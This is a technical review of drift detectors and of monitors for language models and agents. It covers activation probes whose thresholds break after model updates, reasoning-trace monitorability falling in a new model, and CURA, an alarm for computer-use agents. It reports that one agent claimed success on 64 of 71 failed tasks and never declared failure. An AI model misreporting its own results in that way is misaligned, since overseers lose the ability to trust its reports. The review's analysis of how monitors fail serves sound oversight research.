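Generated streams are much tidier than real ones, so Cerqueira and colleagues insert changes into seven real datasets, for example by swapping two labels or permuting the input columns. They first shuffle each dataset because it may already contain unrecorded changes. They acknowledge that shuffling also removes seasonal patterns and correlation between neighbouring readings. The stream is then close to exchangeable until the inserted change, so a detector's false-alarm rate in this test is a poor guide to its rate on a support assistant whose traffic dips every Sunday.

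Changes are also far more common in benchmarks than in deployment. On a test stream of 90,000 readings with five changes, a detector that catches every change and raises one false alarm per 10,000 readings would raise about nine false alarms and five correct ones, so about 36 percent of its alarms would be correct. At a company with 10,000 conversations a day, one reading per conversation and one model change in 100 days, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

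Most tests of error-based detectors supply the correct label right after each prediction, whereas a lender would have to wait a year for it. The scoring also treats every inserted change as worth an alarm, so a detector gets full credit for reporting a change that an operator would consider harmless.

### False alarms under continuous monitoring

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, examines how often detectors raise false alarms when an operator runs them repeatedly. It covers five methods that compare incoming data with a reference: the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy, LSDD and adversarial validation. LSDD estimates the squared difference between the two distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell old data from new and treats success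 as a sign of drift.

PSI gave frequent false alarms in small batches and became much more stable above about 200 samples. Sampling noise may explain the difference. By the formula Ba recommends for PSI, with ten categories and a large reference window, noise alone pushes the index above the customary threshold of 0.10 in about 35 percent of batches of 100 but only 2 percent of batches of 200. With 20 categories, the same formula gives false alarms in about 39 percent of batches of 200, so 200 samples are not always enough.

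The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy and LSDD were more reliable than PSI in small batches, but their false-alarm rates kept fluctuating as batches grew, roughly as expected of significance tests. A test at the 5 percent level should give false alarms in 5 percent of unchanged batches of any size, so larger batches help it detect real changes but don't make false alarms rarer.

The paper also evaluates the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes, as theory predicts for any stricter significance level.

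Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues at Delft (2022) studied a similar question in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, which they describe as the first study to compare detectors that track errors with detectors that compare distributions. They used three artificial datasets, with ten random seeds for each, and two real ones. The design could measure false alarms only coarsely. Each artificial stream had just two test batches before the change, so the false-alarm rate in a single run could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Even over ten seeds, one false alarm adds 5 percentage points to the rate.

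The Delft study also tested streams in which one class was more common than the other. It went no further than a ratio of one to two, because the detectors found no drift in more lopsided data. If 2 percent of refund claims are fraudulent, the ratio is one to 49, which is far more lopsided than that limit.

The results on its two real datasets depend heavily on what counts as a change. In the Australian electricity data, three previously constant columns began to fluctuate when a new market opened on 2 May 1997. This was a real regime change and easy to see. In the airline data, the change treated as drift is the weekend. The reference data come from a Monday and a Tuesday, and an alarm on Friday counts as a correct detection. An airline would probably consider it a false alarm, because the weekend is a regular part of the weekly cycle.

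### Disagreement between decision trees

Error-based detectors need labels, and detectors that compare inputs raise alarms about harmless changes. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tests a method meant to avoid both problems. The test uses an ensemble of 100 models that predict together. The method splits each new batch in half, labels both halves with the opposite of the ensemble's own predictions, and trains one copy of the ensemble on each half. It raises an alarm if the pattern of disagreement among the models differs between the two copies.

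This worked fairly well with small neural networks and badly with decision trees. On one artificial stream with abrupt changes, the neural networks took 490 readings on average to detect a change and had no false alarms. The trees took 2,000 readings and had 18 false alarms. HDDM-A, a detector that uses labels to track errors, took 61 readings and had two false alarms. Sá Neves and colleagues suspect that the trees are too rigid, because they learn mostly by adding branches and rarely revise old ones. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

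A detector that raises alarms often can have short delays even if it is poor at detecting changes. In the same experiment, OCDD, which compares inputs, had an average delay of only 149 readings on three SEA streams with abrupt changes, but it also had 190 false alarms on each stream. At most 52,500 of the 90,000 readings lay outside the detection windows, so there was a false alarm at least every 276 readings on average. A timer that went off every 276 readings, without using the data, would have an average delay of 138. OCDD's figures were identical on all three streams, which also suggests that its alarms had little to do with the changes.

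### Simulated robots with faulty sensors

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studies monitors for agents that act continuously. The agents control four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper. For each robot, Hong trains a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. The monitor's reading is the squared prediction error. Each episode starts with 300 normal steps. For the remaining 700, Hong adds an offset to the velocity readings and increases it by ε at every step. The experiment covers 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

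The monitors used three kinds of detector. One compared a smoothed error with its normal mean, another tracked the error's variance, and the third checked whether errors exceeded a high percentile of normal errors. In every case, the detector went from almost never detecting drift to almost always detecting it as ε rose through a narrow range.

The hopper often fell before a detector raised an alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper is fragile and falls in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, but the result still shows that a delay that is short by the standards of most benchmarks can be longer than the time to failure.

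Hong also reports that CUSUM had a false-positive rate above 95 percent even without drift. Hong attributes this to CUSUM's assumption of stationary noise, whose distribution stays the same over time, whereas a world model's errors vary between phases of an episode. This is possible, but the paper includes neither the CUSUM settings nor a test of stationarity.

Running a standard chart for too long may explain the false alarms more simply than non-stationarity. On stationary, independent, normal readings, a two-sided CUSUM with the usual settings raises a false alarm after 465 readings on average. Over 700 steps, it would raise at least one in about 78 percent of episodes, or about 53 percent if it watched only for increases. This could account for most of Hong's 95 percent if that rate counts episodes, as the paper's other detection rates do. Squared errors are also occasionally very large,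 and neighbouring errors are probably correlated. Both add false alarms even if the noise doesn't change over time. Hong could separate these explanations by shuffling the normal errors and running CUSUM again. If the false alarms remained, non-stationarity wouldn't be the main cause.

The result is a good reason to calibrate CUSUM on real normal data before using it, but it doesn't support Hong's conclusion that the method is "fundamentally unsuited" to such signals.

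A second set of experiments replaced the growing offset with one that swings between −ε and +ε every 100 steps. No detector flagged it at any value of ε. The prediction error is squared, so an offset of −0.5 adds as much to it as one of +0.5. This conflicts with Hong's explanation that the positive and negative deviations cancel, leaving no information about the disturbance in the error.

The two disturbances also differ greatly in size. At ε = 0.01, the growing offset reaches 7 by the end of the episode, while the swinging one never exceeds 0.01, so it isn't surprising that the detectors found only the larger one. But size may not explain everything, because at ε = 0.5 the square of the swinging offset averages 0.125, well above the hopper's normal error of 0.002. Much of the offset may cancel when the monitor subtracts the prediction from the next reading, since consecutive readings carry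 nearly the same offset. A constant offset of the same size would have been a fairer comparison, and it would have introduced an abrupt regime change, which these experiments don't include.

### Rolling and frozen baselines in a simulated agent

In theory, a rolling baseline absorbs an abrupt change at a rate set by its update weight. Experimental evidence of this contamination is more limited. The most direct example among these studies is in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), a single-author preprint about agents given permission to use certain tools.

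The simulated agent chooses one of six tools at each step. At first, 75 percent of its choices are safe tools, 20 percent are borderline and 5 percent are risky. From step 50, these shares move steadily towards 15, 75 and 10 percent at the end of the 300-step run. One monitor compares the agent's tool use with its recent history, using a rolling window of 30 steps. Its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by step 299, even though the agent was still moving away from its original behaviour. Another monitor uses a baseline frozen before the drift. Its score was 0.154 for the first 50 steps, crossed the alarm threshold of 0.20 at step 256 and was 0.217 at the end.

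Fernandez attributes the score's fall from 0.388 to 0.270 to contamination of the rolling baseline. That is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, and some of the fall may be noise. The comparison uses one random seed and has no run without drift to show how much the scores vary by chance. If an agent uses a type of tool half the time, that type's share of a 30-step window has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The fall also doesn't quite match the theory, in which steady drift leaves a constant gap to an exponentially weighted baseline.

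The monitors differ in their inputs as well as their baselines. Both scores use the mix of tools, but the frozen score also includes the tools' average riskiness and the depth of delegation (how far the agent passes tasks down a chain of other agents). This difference matters most in a second scenario, where the agent delegates more and more deeply but keeps roughly the same tools. The frozen score reached 0.389 and the rolling score ended at 0.201, but a rolling monitor that measured depth might have done much better. Computing the same score against both baselines would have isolated the effect of the baseline.

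The frozen measure continued to work in longer and repeated runs. In a 1,000-step version of the first scenario, its score rose to 0.229. In a test built on LangGraph, a software framework for agents, it crossed the threshold an average of 126 steps after drift began, with a standard deviation of 8 across six random seeds. Fernandez reports no rolling score for either test.

All of these simulations use gradual drift. Fernandez's guarantee on detection delay assumes a limit on how much behaviour can change in one step, and he writes that abrupt shifts fall outside it. An abrupt change should produce a clearer case of absorption than his simulation does, but his data don't show one.

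The paper's main theoretical result, which Fernandez calls the Non-Identifiability Theorem, concerns a different kind of monitor, which checks actions against rules. Let A₀ be the set of action sequences that count as acceptable when the agent receives its permissions, and let g be a signal that equals 1 if a sequence breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, no function of g can determine whether a sequence belongs to A₀. Fernandez proves this by finding two sequences with g = 0, one inside A₀ and one outside it. Any function of g must give the same answer for both.

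For example, the support company might allow its assistant to grant any refund under 50 euros. An assistant that refunds 5 percent of customers and one that refunds 60 percent both follow the rule, so the rule checker can't distinguish them.

The theorem assumes that the checker evaluates each action separately against fixed rules. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement system he knows of works this way, but many systems limit the number of actions per hour, which makes the check depend on earlier actions. The proof also requires acceptable behaviour to involve more than following the rules, a condition missing from the theorem's formal statement. If "acceptable" meant only "breaks no rule", g would identify it perfectly. Under these conditions, the result is correct and fairly modest. It gives a reason to measure overall behaviour as well as check individual actions, but it doesn't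 show that a frozen baseline is better than a rolling one. The simulations add little support for the theorem because the forbidden tools weren't among the six the agent could choose, so it could never break the rule against using them.

### A perfect score on artificial streams

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) makes the strongest claim of these studies: no false alarms and no missed changes. Its method tries to identify the kind of change as well as detect it. It trains one classifier to tell whether a case comes from the reference window or the recent one using only the input X, and another that also sees the outcome Y. If X alone is enough to tell the windows apart, the inputs have changed. If adding Y improves the classifier, the relation between input and outcome has changed.

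For the support company, questions about a new product would produce the first result, and a shorter return period would produce the second. The distinction matters when deciding whether to retrain. When the rule linking inputs to labels changed in one of Oda's streams, retraining raised the model's accuracy from 60 to 86 percent. When only the inputs changed, retraining on 2,000 labels raised it only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent.

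Oda used four families of artificial streams, each with 20,000 readings and ten random seeds. Two families changed the labelling rule halfway through, one changed only the inputs, and one didn't change. The method raised no false alarms in 40 runs and detected all 30 changes, with delays of 500 to 1,650 readings.

Forty runs are too few to show that errors are rare. Oda gives an upper 95 percent confidence limit of about 9 percent of runs for false alarms, and the same calculation for 30 changes gives about 12 percent for misses. The runs contain at most 500,000 readings without a change, so the result is compatible with one false alarm per 136,000 readings, or about one every two weeks for a company with 10,000 conversations a day.

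The comparison with older detectors is also less decisive than it looks. DDM raised false alarms on unchanged streams at every setting in Oda's tests, but it raised none on most streams in the experiments of Sá Neves and colleagues, and Iovine and colleagues rank it among the detectors with the fewest. Oda paired DDM with a logistic model, and the earlier table shows how much the choice of model can matter. Oda does report favourable results for one competitor, WATCH, a monitor based on conformal test martingales, which needed only 34 to 51 readings to detect the change in one family of streams. But at every threshold tried, WATCH raised false alarms on 40 percent of the fresh unchanged streams, even though Oda had calibrated it to zero false alarms on other streams from the same generator.

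The need for labels is the main obstacle to deploying the method. When Oda delayed labels by 1,000 readings, the method took 2,300 readings to detect changes in the labelling rule, up from 1,300. With a delay of 2,000, it took 3,300. Detection of changes in the inputs was unaffected because it needs no labels. An operator who learns the correct answers months late would therefore also learn months late of a harmful change in the relation between input and outcome. The method also requires labels to arrive before their cases leave the window.

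Oda also ran the method on real insect sensor recordings with five documented change points. The method found a change in both the inputs and the relation at each point, but the counts of zero false alarms and zero misses come only from the artificial streams. This limitation is common, as only a small share of monitoring methods have been evaluated in live production.

A drift monitor calibrated on one dataset can fail badly on another, even when both come from the same source. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, built a monitor that compares each recording with frozen references for genuine and fake speech. They set the threshold for each type so that 95 percent of its training recordings fell within it. The monitor flagged 18 to 81 percent of test recordings from the same benchmark as the training data, depending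 on the benchmark and the deepfake detector. The test recordings had new speakers and new speech synthesis methods, and in the benchmark with the highest alert rates, genuine speech had also moved away from the reference.

In every setting, the monitor reduced the share of fake recordings that the system accepted without an alert to less than 1 percent. In one case, that share fell from 59 to 0.15 percent, but the monitor sent 99.7 percent of all recordings to review.

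## Tests of monitors for language models and agents when the model changes

The deepfake monitor failed when new kinds of recordings arrived, although the detector it monitored had not changed. A model update changes the monitored system itself, even though customers may keep sending the same messages.

A model update is a regime change for every monitor calibrated on the old model, even if the new model is better. How often a monitor raises alarms depends on the share b of cases that are harmful, the detection rate d (the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm).

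alarm rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

The operator estimated the monitor's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f on data from the old model. A model update can change both of these and the share of cases that are harmful, b, but the dashboard shows only the alarm rate. If that rate falls from 2 to 1 percent overnight, harmful cases may have become rarer, or the monitor may have become worse at detecting them.

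### The dispute over GPT-4

The simplest monitor of a language model is a fixed set of questions that the operator asks repeatedly. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used this method to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. Many people took GPT-4's drop as proof that it had got worse.

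However, all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, and gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", whatever the number. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. In most cases, all four versions listed the possible factors and then answered without doing the arithmetic. On a test that contains only primes, switching from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite" lowers the score from almost full marks to almost none. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the test gave no evidence of a loss of ability.

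In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. The June figure fits the explanation that GPT-4's default answer changed, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on a balanced test. The March figure fits less well, because always answering "prime" would also have scored 50 percent. If half of the numbers were composite and GPT-4 still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70 percent of the composites.

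The choice of composites may account for this. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. Most composite numbers of this size have such a factor, and a test that includes them is much easier. So the March version may have been able to spot easy composites but not hard ones. If so, the June version lost some ability, though far less than the original figures suggested.

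An alarm on the original test would have been correct if the monitor was meant to detect changes in behaviour, but mostly false if it was meant to detect a loss of mathematical ability. The reading would have been the same in both cases, but adding a few dozen composite numbers to the question set would have been enough to tell them apart.

The code test in the same paper had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent the output directly to a program that runs the code and checks the results. GPT-4's pass rate dropped from 52 to 10 percent and GPT-3.5's from 22 to 2 percent. The prompt asked for code only, but the June versions had begun to put quotation marks around their code, probably to make it display well in a chat window, and the marks stopped it from running. With the extra text removed, neither model showed a decline. GPT-4's pass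 rate rose from 52 to 70 percent and GPT-3.5's from 46 to 48 percent, although GPT-4's improvement is only nine more solutions and could be partly luck.

The 10 percent figure was still right for a company that feeds the model's output directly into other software, because its product would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability.

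Formatting can also make a model look better or worse than it is. In a question-answering agent built on LangChain, a software framework, GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2 percent with the March version to 37.8 percent with the later one. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the framework couldn't parse it.

Two smaller results from the paper are more useful for designing a monitor. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9 percent of its answers changed. This is a real example of errors moving from some questions to others while the error rate stays almost the same. A monitor that compared individual answers would have detected the change.

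Language models choose their words partly at random, so a monitor that looks for changes in a model's answers needs a measure of how often they differ when the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues found that 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Such a run, on data known to contain no change, is called a null-calibration control. It shows that randomness accounts for only a small part of the 27 percent.

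### Detecting a silent change through an interface

OpenAI labelled its March and June versions, so users could tell when the model had changed. The support company in the running example gets no notice of changes. It can only send messages through the supplier's interface and read the replies.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample comparison. The user sends a set of prompts several times and keeps the replies as a reference, then later sends the same prompts again. To compare two replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or part of a word). It then computes maximum mean discrepancy from these counts:

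average similarity within the old replies + average similarity within the new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Suppose two old replies agree in 12 positions on average, two new replies also agree in 12, and an old and a new reply agree in 9. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model hasn't changed, all three averages should be about equal, so the result should be close to zero. To see how large the result can get by chance, the user can mix the old and new replies, split them at random and recompute it many times. At the 5 percent level, the user raises an alarm only if the real result is larger than 95 percent of the random ones.

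With 25 prompts and ten replies of at most 50 tokens to each, the test detected quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking (marking text so that its source can be identified later) in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It also detected light fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half of the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It detected most replacements of one model by another every time. But it detected the replacement of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, by its successor Llama 3.1 8B only 76 percent of the time, and this case is the most like an ordinary update.

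If the support company ran such a test every day at the 5 percent level, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. With a daily detection rate of 76 percent, the first correct alarm would come after 1.3 days on average, assuming independent results each day. That is good value for a test that costs less than a dollar a run, although the company would probably want a second test to confirm each alarm.

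In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, chance would explain only one or two, so most of the differences were real. But a difference in replies doesn't prove that a company altered the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that two copies of the same model can give quite different results even when one comes from a reputable provider, apparently because providers run models on different software.

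The same paper reports much lower detection rates. For quantized versions of smaller models, the rate stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, the rate expected by chance from a test at the 5 percent level. The two papers used different set-ups, so both results may be right, but an operator can't assume that the method will generally achieve a 77 percent detection rate. The operator would have to measure both error rates on its own prompts, and should take its reference replies from the same supplier so that differences in software between companies don't cause alarms.

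Later methods are more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some interfaces return along with the reply. One of these probabilities contains far more information than the token the model picked. The method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost of earlier tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for cheap tests that a user without special access could run, and defines the task as deciding whether the model's parameters have changed.

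Most operators have little use for a test that can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Such a small change hardly ever matters to a customer, and the test will also report every harmless adjustment the supplier makes. Gao and colleagues describe a test that compares only whether each reply passes an automatic check. The support company could check whether the reply gives the correct return deadline. The test would then raise alarms only about changes in whether replies get the deadline right, and would miss all other changes.

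### Judges and probes

An automated judge can become unreliable when the judge is replaced, as in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, or when the monitored model changes. In the 2023 programming test, the judge stayed the same, but the monitored model began adding a few quotation marks to its answers, which cut its pass rate by four fifths. A language model used as the judge would probably ignore the quotation marks, but other changes of style may mislead it.

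Activation probes depend even more directly on the monitored model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and flags the message if the sum reaches a threshold. The weights are useful on a new model only if it represents the relevant information the same way the old one did.

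In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then applied the frozen probes to altered versions of the same models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that were actually unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

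After quantization, AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in only 1.9 percent of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, it dropped that much in 43 percent of combinations. When Duan fine-tuned a quantized model, the figure was 54 percent. Drops this large were most common for probes for personal information, at 57 percent of combinations, and least common for probes for unsafe requests, at 8 percent.

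The experiment's 2,520 combinations are far from independent, because they come from two models and many differ only in the random subset of data used to train the probe. The percentages may well be different for other models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning does more damage than quantization, but its results don't match Duan's ranking of the probes. On a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, probes trained on the same collection of safe and unsafe prompts as Duan's most stable probes lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals.

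Duan recovered most of the lost performance by training new probes on the updated models. The models still contained the information, but the old probes no longer detected it correctly. How well a probe holds up can also depend on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's results on test questions and applied them to later stages of the model's training. One type kept an AUC of about 0.75 up to the final stage, while another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

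### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

AUC measures only how a probe ranks messages. A deployed probe also has a threshold, and a model update can make the threshold wrong without affecting the ranking. If every score rises by the same amount, harmful messages still score higher than harmless ones, but many more harmless ones cross the threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, and froze the probes and thresholds. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor and measured the change in the false-alarm rate. The table gives five of their 18 results. A ratio of 2 means that the false-alarm rate doubled.

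| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Detection rate, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to fine-tuned | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to 2.5 | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

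In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. (The ratio in the table is higher than these two figures imply because it is the average of the ratios from many random splits of the data.) A company with 10,000 harmless messages a day would go from about 100 false alarms a day to about 1,500, which would be a serious nuisance but easy to notice.

The result in the last row is more dangerous. False alarms almost disappeared, falling to five or six a day at the same company, but the probe also lost half its ability to detect harmful prompts. An engineer who saw only the alarm count might think the update had fixed a noisy monitor.

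A simple calculation gives nearly the same numbers. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmless and harmful prompts, and that harmful prompts score 3 points higher on average. The AUC is then 0.98, and a threshold 2.33 points above the harmless mean gives a false alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 75 percent. If the update lowers every score by 1 point and the threshold stays fixed, the false alarm rate falls to 0.04 percent and the detection rate to 37 percent, but the AUC does not change.

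Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores of harmless prompts to match the new mean and standard deviation. The estimated change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5 percent of 63 cases, and in 77.3 percent of the 22 cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved. The adjustment uses data from after the update, so it can explain the change but not predict it.

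Strict thresholds are especially vulnerable because they lie far out in the tail of the distribution, where a small shift has a large relative effect. After the Mistral update in the first row, false alarms rose to about five times their previous number at the threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate, and to 17 times at the 1 percent threshold.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 results and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the probes had become unreliable. Most of the large increases came from updates that turn a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant, which a company is unlikely to do in a running product. Among nine later updates, mostly from one assistant to the next, the rate changed by a factor of two or more in only three. In the two where it rose, the formatting of the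 prompts had also changed, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

The two papers also report different results for AUC, which often fell in Duan's tests and barely moved in Shire and Kim's. Differences between the probes could explain this. Duan read the activations at the last token of each prompt and reported results for six fixed layers. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, used several times as many training prompts and chose the layer where the probe worked best. Duan's results also show signs of the problem that Shire and Kim describe. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, while the share of positive cases detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent fell by 12 percentage points.

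After an update, an operator can test whether a monitor's threshold still works by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim evaluated a check that estimates the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of these prompts' scores. On a larger set of results that included many more layers, the check detected 91.8 percent of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and raised an alarm in 10.2 percent of the other cases. A rule based on AUC detected only 1.9 percent of the doubled or halved rates. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same scores detected more of them than the check did, but it also raised an alarm in 46 percent of the other cases, because it detects any change in the distribution.

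Testing the probe on harmless prompts cannot establish whether it still detects harmful ones. In the Qwen update, the false-alarm rate stayed almost the same, but the detection rate fell by nearly 5 percentage points. To measure that drop, the operator needs stored prompts known to be harmful.

When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, the probes' false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3 percent of its value, even though the activations were exactly equal in only one of 17 layers. A test for exact equality of the activations would have flagged this harmless difference.

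### Reasoning traces and falling alarm counts

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A second model can read this reasoning trace and raise an alarm if it contains, for example, a plan to issue a refund without permission. Such a monitor depends on what the monitored model writes down. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how reliably an observer can tell from the available evidence, such as the trace, whether a model is misbehaving.

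Monitorability can change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. An operator who moves a trace monitor from an older model to Astra therefore can't assume the old detection rate still applies, even if the monitor and its instructions stay the same.

Lower monitorability can make a system look safer. Suppose that 1 percent of an assistant's actions are harmful, the monitor detects 80 percent of these, and it raises false alarms on 0.5 percent of harmless actions. The alarm rate is then 1.3 percent. After an update, 2 percent of actions are harmful but the monitor detects only 30 percent of them. The alarm rate drops to 1.1 percent, although the assistant does twice as much harm as before. (These figures are hypothetical.)

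The values measured for the update in the last row of the table show a similar effect. If 1 percent of prompts are harmful both before and after the update, the probe's total alarm rate falls from 1.7 to 0.4 percent. Users send as many harmful prompts as before, but the probe misses more of them.

If a monitor raises fewer alarms after a model update, this is only weak evidence that the model behaves better until the operator has measured the monitor's detection rate again on cases known to be harmful. For rare kinds of misbehaviour, there may be very few such cases, and those collected from the old model may not resemble the new model's misbehaviour.

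### CURA, an alarm for computer-use agents

The simplest alarm for an agent is its own report that it has failed. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CURA* with agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They ran two systems on the same 361 tasks. The weaker one, a 7-billion-parameter model, failed at 248 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one, built on qwen3.7-plus, failed at 71 tasks and never declared failure. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those 71 tasks.

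The stronger system did much better than the weaker one but still failed at one task in five. It never declared a failure, while the weaker system declared 142, so a company that counted declared failures might have concluded that the stronger system was perfect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the stronger system also had different software around it. Its instructions were to declare failure only after an unrecoverable error, which may partly explain why it never did.

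CURA monitors an agent's behaviour rather than relying on the agent's own verdict. At each step, it computes six signals, such as how much text the agent produces, how often it writes phrases like "different approach", and whether it keeps returning to the same screens. CURA converts each signal to the number of standard deviations from its mean in successful runs, then feeds their sum into Page's CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5.

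It sets the alarm threshold using only successful runs, some to compute the means and standard deviations and the rest for calibration. The operator first chooses a false-alarm budget, such as 10 percent of successful runs. The procedure then tries thresholds from the highest down, using a binomial test to check whether the calibration runs raise few enough alarms to rule out a true rate above the budget. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed. With 100 calibration runs and a 10 percent budget, a threshold passes only if at most four runs raise an alarm. The chosen threshold's false-alarm rate is within the budget with at least 95 percent probability.

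Calibrating on successes is practical because most agents produce many successful runs and few failures. But it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will detect. Kumar and colleagues measured detection separately. They split the successful runs at random 200 times so that they could count false alarms on runs not used for calibration.

| False-alarm budget | False-alarm rate on held-out runs | Share of failures detected |
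|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% |

The false-alarm rate exceeded the 10 percent budget in 4.5 percent of the 200 repetitions, about as often as the method allows. At these rates, the 361 tasks would produce about 29 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so 64 percent of alarms would be correct. That share depends on the high failure rate and would fall to about 13 percent if only 2 percent of runs failed.

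Much of the signal comes from run length, because failed runs tend to be long. A CUSUM that tracked only the amount of text detected 34 percent of failures with the same budget. CURA detected 61 percent of failures on tasks that involved several programs, but none of the five failures in the word processor and the media player. The failures it missed were typically short and looked normal until the agent wrongly claimed success.

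Kumar and colleagues also tested the monitor after changing the model in one part of the system. The stronger system uses qwen3.7-plus in three roles, to check whether a task is possible, to plan it and to carry it out. They switched only the planner to Claude Opus 5 and left the monitor unchanged. The monitor's AUC for telling failed runs from successful ones fell from 0.828 to 0.717, and its false-alarm rate tripled. If the rate started at the 6.6 percent measured on the calibration runs, about one successful run in five now raised an alarm, twice the 10 percent budget.

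This supports the expectation that a threshold stops being reliable when the model changes, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The paper describes running the new planner only on 70 tasks that the original system had failed, and just 23 of those runs succeeded, so a tripled false-alarm rate would amount to four or five false alarms. These tasks were also harder than average, and hard tasks take longer even when they succeed, which could raise the false-alarm rate without any change of model. Running both planners on the same random sample of tasks would separate the effect of the new planner from that of task difficulty.

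The choice of signals may not carry over to another agent either. Kumar and colleagues retrained a related version of the monitor, one that scores whole runs, from scratch on the weaker agent. Run length and amount of text alone gave an AUC of 0.784. Adding the measure of unexpected screen changes, which had improved predictions for the stronger agent, lowered the AUC to 0.768. The weaker agent tends to fail by repeating itself until it runs out of steps, while the stronger one more often fails by stopping early and reporting success.

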